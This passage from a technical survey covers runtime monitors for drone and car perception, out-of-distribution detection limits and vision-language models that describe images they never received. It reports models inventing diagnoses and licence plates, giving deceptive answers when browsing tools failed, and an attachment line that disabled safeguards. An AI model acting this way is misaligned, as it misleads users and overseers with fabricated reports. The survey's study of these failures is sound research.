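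An autoencoder trained on pictures of gardens should reconstruct a garden well and a car park badly. But the reconstruction error also depends on how much detail a picture contains. Coarse gravel may produce a large error even if it was common in the training data, while a plain white sheet that never appeared there may produce a small one.

### Conformal p-values

An energy of −3 or a reconstruction error of 0.10 is hard to interpret on its own. Conformal methods compare it with the scores of a calibration set, a group of ordinary pictures that the engineers kept out of training. The p-value is the share of calibration pictures that are at least as strange as the new one.

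Suppose ten calibration pictures have reconstruction errors of 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.4 and 4.1. If a new picture has an error of 3.0, two of the ten have a larger one, so its p-value is 2/10 = 0.2, which is unremarkable. If its error is 6.0, the p-value is 0.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a new picture from the same source as the other ten would still have a 1 in 11 chance of being the strangest. Many versions of the method therefore add one to both counts, which gives (0 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 9%. With this correction, the engineers need at least 99 calibration pictures to get a p-value as low as 1%.

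The method limits false alarms whichever score it uses. If the drone rejects pictures with p-values of 5% or less, it rejects at most about 5% of ordinary pictures. The method doesn't limit how many unfamiliar pictures the drone accepts, because the calibration set contains none.

### Adding up evidence over many frames

At ten pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means an alarm every two seconds, so the monitor needs to combine several frames. It can start a running total at 1 and multiply it after each picture:

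new total = old total × 0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, a higher one reduces it, and a lower one increases it. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so three pictures in a row with that p-value raise it from 1 to 125. If the pictures are ordinary and their p-values independent, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that a total starting at 1 ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

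However, pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are not independent. A harmless garden gnome stays in view for many frames, each of which may have a low p-value.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents an early detector of this kind and tests it on simulated emergency braking. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from 20 camera pictures a second. It had been trained on 8,160 pictures with rain between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In one plotted run with heavier rain, the network's error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

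One version of the detector rebuilt each picture ten times with slight variations and calculated a p-value for each rebuilt picture. It combined the p-values into a total like the one above, but averaged over many exponents instead of using only the square root. It then passed the total's logarithm to a CUSUM test. The other version used a network that maps ordinary pictures close to a central point, and combined the distances from that point over the last ten frames.

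The rain stayed within the trained range in 108 of 200 test runs and exceeded it in the other 92. With suitable settings, both versions detected all 92 without a false alarm, after an average of about 0.9 seconds. A car travelling at 90 km/h covers 23 metres in that time. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm limits by a simple search and don't mention using separate runs to do so, so the perfect score may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

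In one normal run, a speed-limit sign lowered the p-values because the autoencoder reconstructed it poorly. The p-values recovered once the car had passed the sign, and the detector raised no alarm. In another experiment, black lines painted on the road were meant to steer a self-driving car off course. The detector correctly flagged all 105 attacks as unusual, but only 69 caused a crash, so its alarms did not distinguish dangerous inputs from harmless ones.

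### Fog, blur and dirty lenses

More recent work covers many more methods. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys 16 monitors but includes no experiments of its own. It concludes that no single monitor covers every risk, and adds that monitors of internal activity often need a lot of computation. Half of the 16 were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), which bear little resemblance to real inputs such as images of a street in the rain.

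The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues gives a more direct comparison, because its artificial damage also included fog and defocus blur. They had fitted the picture-statistics check on undamaged training pictures only, so all of this damage was new to it. Their results are shares of all pictures, but dividing them by the shares that the network read wrongly and correctly gives detection and false-alarm rates:

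| Pictures | Picture check: errors caught | Picture check: false alarms | Internal check: errors caught | Internal check: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Light defocus blur | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

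The picture check finds hardly more misread pictures than rejecting the same number at random would, and in several rows it finds fewer. It detects heavy fog, as intended, but rejects nearly every foggy picture whether or not the network has found the runway. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare in practice. That seems fair for a noisy camera, but fog is common at many airports. The internal check raises fewer false alarms in every row but misses most of the errors.

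A different monitor did better in fog, but it needed a clean copy of each damaged picture, which no vehicle has. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested it on a driving model that explains its decisions in words. The monitor compared the model's explanations for the two pictures and raised an alarm if they differed. The paper counted a shift of more than 5 metres in the planned path as an unsafe event.

| Damage | Unsafe events caught | False alarms |
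|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Light noise | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Heavy noise | 63.3% | 27.1% |

The monitor got worse as the damage increased, because the model often kept giving coherent explanations after its planned path had failed. A car in real fog has no clean copy of its input to compare against, so the figures are for a monitor that could not be installed.

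Catching nearly all errors means accepting many false alarms, even without artificial damage. The best monitor in *TRIM*, which uses several successive laser scans, had a false-alarm rate of 24% when it caught 50% of the errors, 50% when it caught 80%, and 76% when it caught 95%. When the target was 99%, every version raised false alarms on more than 90% of the error-free scans.

There is little evidence on detecting dirty lenses. The closest test, in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), concerns tampering, such as covering the lens. In a trial at higher resolution with unchanged limits, the detector caught 6 of 18 simulated events and raised no false alarms in 12 clean sequences. With so few sequences, the true detection rate could be between 13% and 59%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. A few drops of mud would probably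 be harder to detect than a covered lens.

### Conditions that were not used for tuning

A monitor's designers can test it on fog and adjust its limit until the results look good, but they can't do this for conditions they haven't thought of. Researchers estimate how well a monitor will handle such conditions by leaving one kind of damage out of its training and then testing it on that kind.

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) did this with a monitor that adjusts an object detector's confidence threshold to the current conditions. The table shows the gain over a fixed threshold, on the paper's own scale.

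| Damage | Gain when training included it | Gain when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| Glass blur | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| Fog | −0.003 | −0.006 |

Leaving noise out of the training made almost no difference, perhaps because the monitor had been trained on similar damage. Leaving out glass blur halved the benefit of the adjustment. In fog, the adjustment did slightly more harm than good, even when the training had included fog. The right-hand column comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

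The alarm limit may not carry over to new data either. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, set one monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate on a validation set. In the test, its rate was 26.5%, although it was still good at ranking failures above successes. Another monitor, which measured how much repeated outputs disagreed, had a rate of only 2.3%. A conformal limit has the same weakness, because its false-alarm rate holds only while ordinary inputs still resemble the calibration set.

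### Can a system learn to detect the unfamiliar?

A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt that better training will solve the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no algorithm can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. Learning here means that as the training data grow, the error approaches the lowest that the chosen type of model could achieve, at a rate guaranteed for every case.

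A simple example shows why this fails. Suppose one in ten training pictures shows a garden under snow, and half of the pictures the drone meets in use are unfamiliar. Consider two worlds:

- In the first, every unfamiliar picture shows a swimming pool. The best rule accepts snow and rejects pools, and makes no mistakes.
- In the second, every unfamiliar picture shows a frozen pond under snow that looks exactly like a snowy garden. The best rule rejects snow. It wrongly rejects the snowy gardens, which are 5% of all pictures, whereas accepting snow would be wrong for 50%.

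The training pictures are the same in both worlds, so they can't show which rule to use, and adding more pictures of gardens would not help.

Fang, Li and colleagues also proved that ruling out such lookalikes isn't enough. Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection isn't learnable if the model has limited flexibility, as ordinary neural networks do, and can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. For standard fully connected networks, they show that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but this helps little in practice, because even a grey picture of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels has more than 10^240 possible versions.

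The theorems rule out a universal detector, but a useful one for a limited task may still exist. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule comes close to the best result against every kind of unfamiliar input considered. This condition is plausible for a drone that only has to tell gardens from car parks, but it fails for the snowy garden and the frozen pond. Fang, Li and colleagues say their theory supports detection when the unfamiliar pictures clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

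*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. Several of the negative results then become positive, but the paper also shows that detection can remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Under either definition, a designer who claims that a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs needs to list which ones it detects.

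### Do the scores measure unfamiliarity?

Li and colleagues also object that the usual scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Class scores show whether the network is uncertain between the classes it has learned, and feature distances show whether the input's features are unusual. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat, because it never had to learn features that distinguish cats from aeroplanes.

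They trained one network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats', so the Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. In a larger experiment, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage no real monitor would have. It still couldn't separate the two groups completely, so any method that uses those features would still make some errors.

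Methods based on class scores can also mistake ordinary photographs for unfamiliar ones. They had trouble with photographs that contain several objects, because a network is rightly undecided about which one to name.

Li and colleagues consider several remedies:

- Larger networks trained on more data did better, but improvement on difficult cases was slow.
- Training a network to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar pictures helped it detect most new categories. But its accuracy on familiar objects in a changed style or condition fell by more than 10%.
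- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for unfamiliar objects similar to the examples in training.
- Combining several networks shows where they disagree for lack of data. With enough familiar data they all agree, but unfamiliar inputs still exist.

A generative model estimates how probable a picture is instead of sorting it into classes, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because a rare picture isn't necessarily from a different source. Suppose familiar pictures have an average brightness of 0 on some scale, unfamiliar ones an average of 2, and both a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar pictures rates −2 and +2 as equally improbable, although a picture at −2 is almost certainly familiar. Given one picture of each kind, the model rates the unfamiliar one as less probable 86% of the time. Picking the brighter picture as the unfamiliar one is right 92% of the time,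 but choosing that rule requires knowing that unfamiliar pictures tend to be brighter.

*SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) reports better results with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from data. Li and colleagues had found that a diffusion model's ordinary training error can fail badly as a detector. SCOPED instead combines two measurements of how the model would change an input to make it more typical. It nearly matched the accuracy of the strongest diffusion-based methods with about a tenth of the computation, and it also detected changes in robot-control data. These results are evidence that generative models can work as detectors, but they come from chosen tests and don't remove the problem in the brightness example.

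### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether the network's answer is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input out-of-model-scope if the particular network gets it wrong. Like Ferreira and colleagues, they recommend judging a monitor by the wrong answers it catches.

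They also point out that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened small photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the pictures become out-of-distribution, whereas each answer is either right or wrong. In tests with 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures, two networks and six monitors, they found that good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that the best monitor for that task isn't necessarily the best at catching errors. Monitors in their tests also improved when fitted only to the training pictures that the network got right.

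Judging a detector by errors is harder once somebody acts on its alarms. If a robot stops after an alarm and nothing bad happens, the alarm may have been false or may have prevented an accident. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by learned models, notes that counting false alarms requires separate evidence of whether a failure was developing. Researchers can get this evidence in a simulator by running the same situation again without stopping the robot.

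Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful when no reliable error detector exists, particularly for conditions in which nobody has tested the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which tests whether a landing network's internal activity contains the features that its position estimate has been shown to depend on. If they are missing, the system discards the estimate, even if the picture looks normal and the network's confidence is high. On the drone, such a check might accept the mat in the snow if its edges were still visible. But it would also accept the replayed picture of the empty lawn, which contains every feature the network needs.

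## Missing and nonsensical inputs to language and vision models

Sometimes no picture arrives at all, not even a replayed one like that of the empty lawn. Suppose the drone's operator also sends a photograph of the garden to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes pictures and text and answers in text, and asks, "Is anybody standing on the landing mat?" If the upload fails and the model receives only the question, it should reply that it has no picture. Many models instead reply that the mat is clear.

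Software can detect that a barometer has stopped because it receives no readings, but a vision model that receives no image can still return an ordinary sentence. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mirage effect" for cases where a model describes visual input that does not exist, without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is assuming something. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model has a real picture but adds false details, such as a dog on the lawn. Scoring the answers doesn't expose a mirage, because a model that says a mat is clear without seeing it will be right whenever the mat is clear, which it usually is.

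### Why a model answers without its input

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to how these models are trained. Each training example has a picture, a question and the correct answer, and the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer.

Suppose the answer to the question about the mat is "no" in 95% of the training examples. A model that reads every picture perfectly has a penalty of 0, while one that ignores the pictures and always gives "no" a probability of 95% has an average penalty of about 0.20. If the answers were evenly split, the penalty for ignoring the pictures would be 0.69. In general, the difference between the two models' average penalties is the information that the picture adds once the question is known, written I(A; V | Q) for answer A, picture V and question Q. When the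 answer is mostly predictable from the question's wording, using the picture reduces the penalty only slightly, so training does little to make the model use it.

Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so the penalty doesn't depend on how the model handles them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that when a picture is missing or mismatched, the model answers as if it had the picture most likely to go with the question.

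One of their experiments supports the general account. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, extra training only on questions paired with the right pictures. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but the training also nearly eliminated its tendency to object when the picture was blank or belonged to another question. In those cases, the share of mirages rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

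The wording of a request also matters. The question "Is anybody standing on the mat?" presupposes a picture with a mat in it. Instructing the same model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, with no extra training.

### How often models described pictures they never received

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories from X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without the pictures. They tested models from late 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty.

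On average, the models confidently described visual details of missing images more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The instruction was meant to ground their answers in the image, but it also implied that an image was present.

Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, in one non-existent photograph and 98 people in another. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both gave anatomical details that fit their answers.

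The models produced fewer mirages on the companies' chat websites than through the programming interfaces (APIs) that other software uses to call them. Asadi and colleagues infer that the websites have extra safeguards. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to a message seemed to disable these safeguards. This is worrying for automated systems, because a program might well add such a line before it detects that the upload has failed.

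### A bias towards disease

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times each to make a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace (ECG), tissue slide and photograph of a mole, without providing the images or trace. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered both. The invented diseases included heart attacks that need immediate treatment and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

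Ahmed and colleagues suggest this happens because people tend to collect and publish pictures that show something noteworthy, so a model that fills in a typical picture fills in a diseased one. This fits the results, though the test covered one model and every request falsely stated that it had one attachment. The test shows which diagnoses the model invents, but not how often it would give one to a patient whose upload failed. In another test, GPT-5 made the opposite error, writing a normal report for a chest X-ray that did not exist, which could falsely reassure a patient.

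### High scores without pictures

If a model can answer the questions in a vision test without the pictures, its score may be a poor measure of its vision. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests, with and without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the pictures. The figure for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests at the upper end.

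GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a test about microscope pictures, without seeing the pictures. It scored 61.5% with the pictures, so it kept 71% of its score without them. Random guessing would score 20%, because each question has five options. Subtracting 20 points from both scores reduces the share to 57%, which is still high for a test of vision.

Asadi and colleagues got the most extreme result from a language model that could not process images. They trained the model, which had 3 billion parameters (small by current standards), on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On questions kept back from training, it beat all the large vision models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the test's questions and answers were written.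 The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 of these questions, so the result is stronger evidence about the test than about anyone's ability to read an X-ray.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, calls the study damning and says the chest X-ray result is a sign that something is "deeply wrong". This is fair as a comment on the test, but it doesn't establish that the large models cannot use images, since GPT-5.1 scored almost 18 points higher with the microscope pictures than without them. Asadi and colleagues say that they do not claim models never use images.

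### Telling a model to guess

Test designers often look for flawed questions by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the picture out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests they tried when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

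They suggest that, when told the picture is missing, the model relies on obvious clues in the question, and that otherwise it also draws on hidden patterns in the test. They did not examine the model's internal workings, and an added instruction can change answers for other reasons. Whatever the explanation, asking a model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without the picture.

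The proposed fix for the tests, called B-Clean, is to run every model without pictures and delete each question that at least one model answers correctly. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three-quarters of the questions in each test. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240. Scores dropped, and two models swapped ranks on two of the three tests.

| Test | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
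|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The cleaned scores need careful interpretation because B-Clean also deletes questions that models guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would delete about half of a flawless test. The remaining questions are those that every model got wrong without the picture. A model that ignored the pictures and repeated its earlier answers would therefore score zero, which helps explain how GPT-5.1 could end up below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the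 cleaning.

### Results for later models

A newer model is not necessarily better at noticing a missing image. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published before the Stanford study, describes a test in which models received questions about scientific charts without the charts. GPT-5.1 tried to answer 34% of the time. Its successor, GPT-5.2, did so 88.8% of the time when the prompt imposed a strict format such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time when the format was looser.

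OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized the required format over reporting that the chart was missing. That accounts for the gap between 88.8% and 54%, but even with the looser format the rate was well above GPT-5.1's. The drone's operator could avoid part of the problem by allowing three answers, "yes", "no" and "no usable picture", because a program that accepts only yes or no leaves the model no correct reply when the picture is unusable.

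*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, among them the later Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Each question was paired with four images: its own picture, a picture of the same general kind, a picture of a different kind and a black rectangle. The models answered despite an unsuitable image in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases, which is 76% to 100% of the cases where the image was unsuitable. These results show that the problem did not disappear with the models of late 2025, but comparing them with the Stanford rates doesn't show whether models have improved, because this test, unlike Stanford's, always supplied an image.

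In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the mirage rate in one family of open models fell as model size increased, from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion.

### Looking for mirages in internal activity

A model might also ignore a picture that has arrived safely. The answer alone can't reveal this, so Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of it in the activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. Their method has four steps:

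1. Rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning, and run every version with and without the picture.
2. Label the reply "mirage-like" if both runs give the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the run without the picture admits that it needs one.
3. Where possible, take one reply of each kind to versions of the same question, so that the topic and the picture are the same.
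4. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's internal activity.

The test sets had equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives combined results for all questions, based on the main stream of activity that passes from layer to layer.

| Classifier's input | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-32B-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the reply only | 64.9% | 52.2% |
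| Activity with the picture | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Change in activity when the picture is removed | 91.8% | 77.4% |

A probe that reads a single run is therefore only seven to nine points better than one that counts words. This is some evidence of an internal signal, but it is far too weak to use for deciding whether a drone may land. The probe in the last row is much better, but it needs a second run without the picture. An operator with both runs could compare the two answers directly, which is how the labels were made.

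The labels are also uncertain. A model might read "pneumonia" correctly from an X-ray and give the same answer without the X-ray, because the question hints at the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximate and that they have found a correlation, not a cause. They hypothesize that one name covers two processes, in which the model either answers from the text alone or forms something like a false picture internally. If so, cleaning the text of the training data would help only with the first.

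Ahmed and colleagues ran the published code as a detector on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the detector, the mirage rate was 13.1%, compared with 6.4% for a version of the model trained to decline. The detector also kept fewer correct answers on valid images, 39.4% compared with 50.6%.

### Questions with false or missing premises

Text questions can also be unanswerable. "When did the drone land?" has no answer if the drone never took off, and "Is this dose safe?" can't be answered without the patient's weight. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions that a model should decline or query, including some with false premises or too little information. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at this by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

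OpenAI found something similar in programming. When the code GPT-5.2 was supposed to change did not match the task, the model tended to write the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model did not falsely claim success, but it is less benign if the mismatch occurred because someone opened the wrong project.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in medical conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for additional information much less often than GPT-5.2 and did worse at asking when information might be missing. Its overall score on the same set of criteria still rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, so a higher overall score doesn't show that a model handles missing inputs better.

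Training a model to decline unanswerable questions doesn't teach it to notice blank or wrong pictures. After Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline such questions about valid pictures, it still produced mirages in 77.3% of cases where the picture was blank or wrong.

### Tool results that are wrong without an error message

Software agents get much of their input from tools, such as search engines, calculators and databases. A tool's failure is easiest to detect when the tool returns an error. OpenAI gave its models questions that required web browsing and made every browsing call return an error. GPT-5.1 gave a deceptive answer in 9.4% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 9.1%. These rates are not negligible, given that the models could read the error messages.

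When a tool returns a wrong result without an error message, the model has less evidence that the tool failed. *Tools Fail* (2024) tested language models with a calculator that returned incorrect results and found that they tended to trust it too much. Warning the models that the tool could be wrong helped.

The coherence checks used for sensors can catch some of these errors. Suppose the calculator is asked to multiply 120 by 131, and the correct answer is 15,720. The agent can reject 15,725 because any multiple of 120 ends in zero, and it can reject 157,200 because a rough estimate shows that it is about ten times too large. But 15,620 passes both tests, and the agent would have to repeat the calculation a different way to find the error.

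An empty result is more likely to mislead. If an agent searches a database for people living near the landing site and gets an empty list, the area may be uninhabited, or the agent's login may have expired. Tool designers can separate the two cases by returning a status and the number of records searched along with the list. An agent that sees "0 of 0 records match" instead of "0 of 40,000 records match" can then tell that the tool didn't search any records. The agent can also search for a record it knows exists, and distrust the tool if that record is missing.

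### Robots with blank or degraded cameras

A robot policy, the model that turns camera pictures and instructions into movements, usually has no way to report that a picture is missing, whereas a chatbot can do so in text. If a drone's camera goes black, a policy trained to steer it still produces a speed and a direction ten times a second, because every possible output is a movement.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered the inputs of several such policies in simulated tasks with a robot arm. Modest changes, such as moving the camera or the arm's starting position, cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and further tests indicated that the policies tended to ignore the instructions altogether. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that policies kept grasping when an irrelevant object replaced the one they were meant to pick up, and that replacing the instruction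 with meaningless text did not change their movements, which seemed to be memorised. This is the robot's equivalent of a mirage, and it can go unnoticed as long as the scene matches the training data.

These results show that smooth, purposeful movement is poor evidence that the camera works. They come from simulations with altered inputs, so they don't measure how often a real robot with a dirty lens would fail.

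### Checking the input outside the model

Before sending a request to the model, ordinary software can check that a file is attached, has the expected size and opens as a picture. These checks take almost no computation, don't rely on the model's judgement and catch every upload that fails completely. Simple pixel statistics, such as how much the brightness varies, catch black frames.

Neither check detects an undamaged picture that is irrelevant to the question. To catch these, Miah and colleagues use CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text. They divide the picture into small patches and measure how well the patches match the question at each layer of CLIP. The score combines the whole picture's final match, the matches of the ten best patches in the later layers, and how much those patches' matches improve from early to late layers. They expect a relevant picture to match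 the question better in the deeper layers.

This score alone cut the mirage rate to 7.5% of all cases, or 10% of the unsuitable pictures. If all these mistakes involved wrong pictures of the right general kind, which are the hardest to detect, the check would miss 30% of such pictures. A version that also uses pixel statistics and the model's own assessment had a mirage rate of 5.9% to 7.2%. The additional checks added 0.17 seconds to the 2.7 seconds the vision-language model took. For videos and sets of pictures, the method examines only the first frame or picture, so it would not detect a camera that goes black a moment later.

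### Asking the model to confirm its input

An operator can also tell the model to check first whether the picture fits the question. Miah and colleagues found that this helped capable models, but weaker ones still labelled most pictures as suitable.

It can also make a model far too cautious. Ahmed and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 500 questions with sound pictures and 1,500 with blank or wrong ones:

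| Remedy | Mirages on blank or wrong pictures | Sound pictures declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to decline when unsure of the evidence | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Model classifies the picture before answering | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Separate model compares picture and question | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Model trained to decline | 6.0% | 29.2% |

Having the model classify the picture first almost eliminated mirages, but it also made the model reject seven in ten valid pictures, so a drone with that check would fail to make most of its deliveries.

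### Repeating the query without the input

The input-removal test compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the picture. If the answers don't differ, the model may not have used the picture. Asadi and colleagues recommend the test for evaluating models and for monitoring them in use. They report that in a companion study of heart-imaging models, a system that combined such comparisons with checks between different kinds of data had a mirage rate of zero and kept its diagnostic accuracy.

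The test roughly doubles the computation, and it works better for questions with many possible answers, such as which objects are near the mat and what colour they are. If the question is whether the mat is clear, the test can raise many false alarms. For example, if the mat is empty on 95% of landings and the model answers "clear" whenever it has no picture, its answers with and without the picture will agree on 95% of landings, even if it reads every real picture correctly. The test will raise a false alarm on each of those landings.

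The test can also fail to detect a missing picture. Gemini 3 Pro gave different diagnoses when Asadi and colleagues repeated the same request without a picture, so two runs may differ by chance even if neither received the picture. The operator would have to repeat each version several times to see whether the picture changes the answers more than chance does. A picture of the wrong garden may also pass the test, because the answers may differ when the model accurately describes that garden.

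In a related test, similar to the drone's small random movements, the software could print a random four-digit number in the corner of each picture and ask the model to read it out. A model without the picture would guess the number correctly about once in 10,000 attempts. The test needs only one run, but it would show only that the model had received the picture. The model might read the number and still give the usual answer to the question about the mat without checking the picture.

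### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues changed how the model is trained. Their method first trains it to match questions with the right pictures. It then presents each question four times: with its own picture, a black picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind. The correct response to the last three is to decline to answer.

They applied it to ten open models, some of them several times with different random starting conditions, for 15 training runs in all. The mirage rate fell in every run, from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average results of four runs were:

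| Picture | Mirages before | Mirages after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

Training has to include each kind of bad input. Adding only black pictures eliminated mirages on black pictures but left the mirage rate at 91.6% on wrong pictures. The improvement did carry over to subjects that Ahmed and colleagues had left out of training, and to a separate test built differently.

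The trained model also declines to answer questions about some valid pictures. Over the four runs, all with the same recipe, it declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of them. One run with another model, InternVL3-8B, reached the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of the valid pictures. Engineers can adjust this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one case, this cut the share of valid pictures declined from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. The trained model also declined more often as pictures became blurrier, which would be useful for a dirty lens, but only if the blur hides what the question is about.

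In the comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training did no better on mirages than the best outside checks, but the trained model kept more correct answers on sound pictures (45.4%, compared with 38.4% with the separate model that compared picture and question). Training can improve answers as well, whereas an outside check can only block them. But training requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

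The absolute rates are probably too high, because the automated judge overcounted. People who reviewed a sample agreed with about 60% of the mirages it had flagged. They found cases with a wrong picture of the same kind the hardest to judge. Two reviewers disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 cases with black pictures.

For the drone, a similar wrong picture would be a clear photograph of the neighbour's garden with an empty mat on the lawn. A better model might not help, because nothing in the picture contradicts the question. The software could catch the mistake by comparing the time and position stored with the file to the drone's own before it sends the question.

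## Degenerate output: loops, noise and constant answers

Output is degenerate when it no longer depends on the input, so that a different input would have led to the same answer, or to a different one only by chance. A model that receives a photograph of the wrong garden gives a wrong answer, but its output is not degenerate, because the answer still depends on the photograph.

Suppose the drone's operator asks the vision-language model to describe each garden before a landing. The model may get stuck in a loop, repeating "There is a hedge on the left" until it reaches the length limit. It may return noise, a string of unrelated word fragments. Or it may give a constant answer, describing every garden as a lawn with an empty mat. Loops fit the definition a little loosely, because the first sentence about the hedge may be true, but the repeats don't depend on what else is in the garden.

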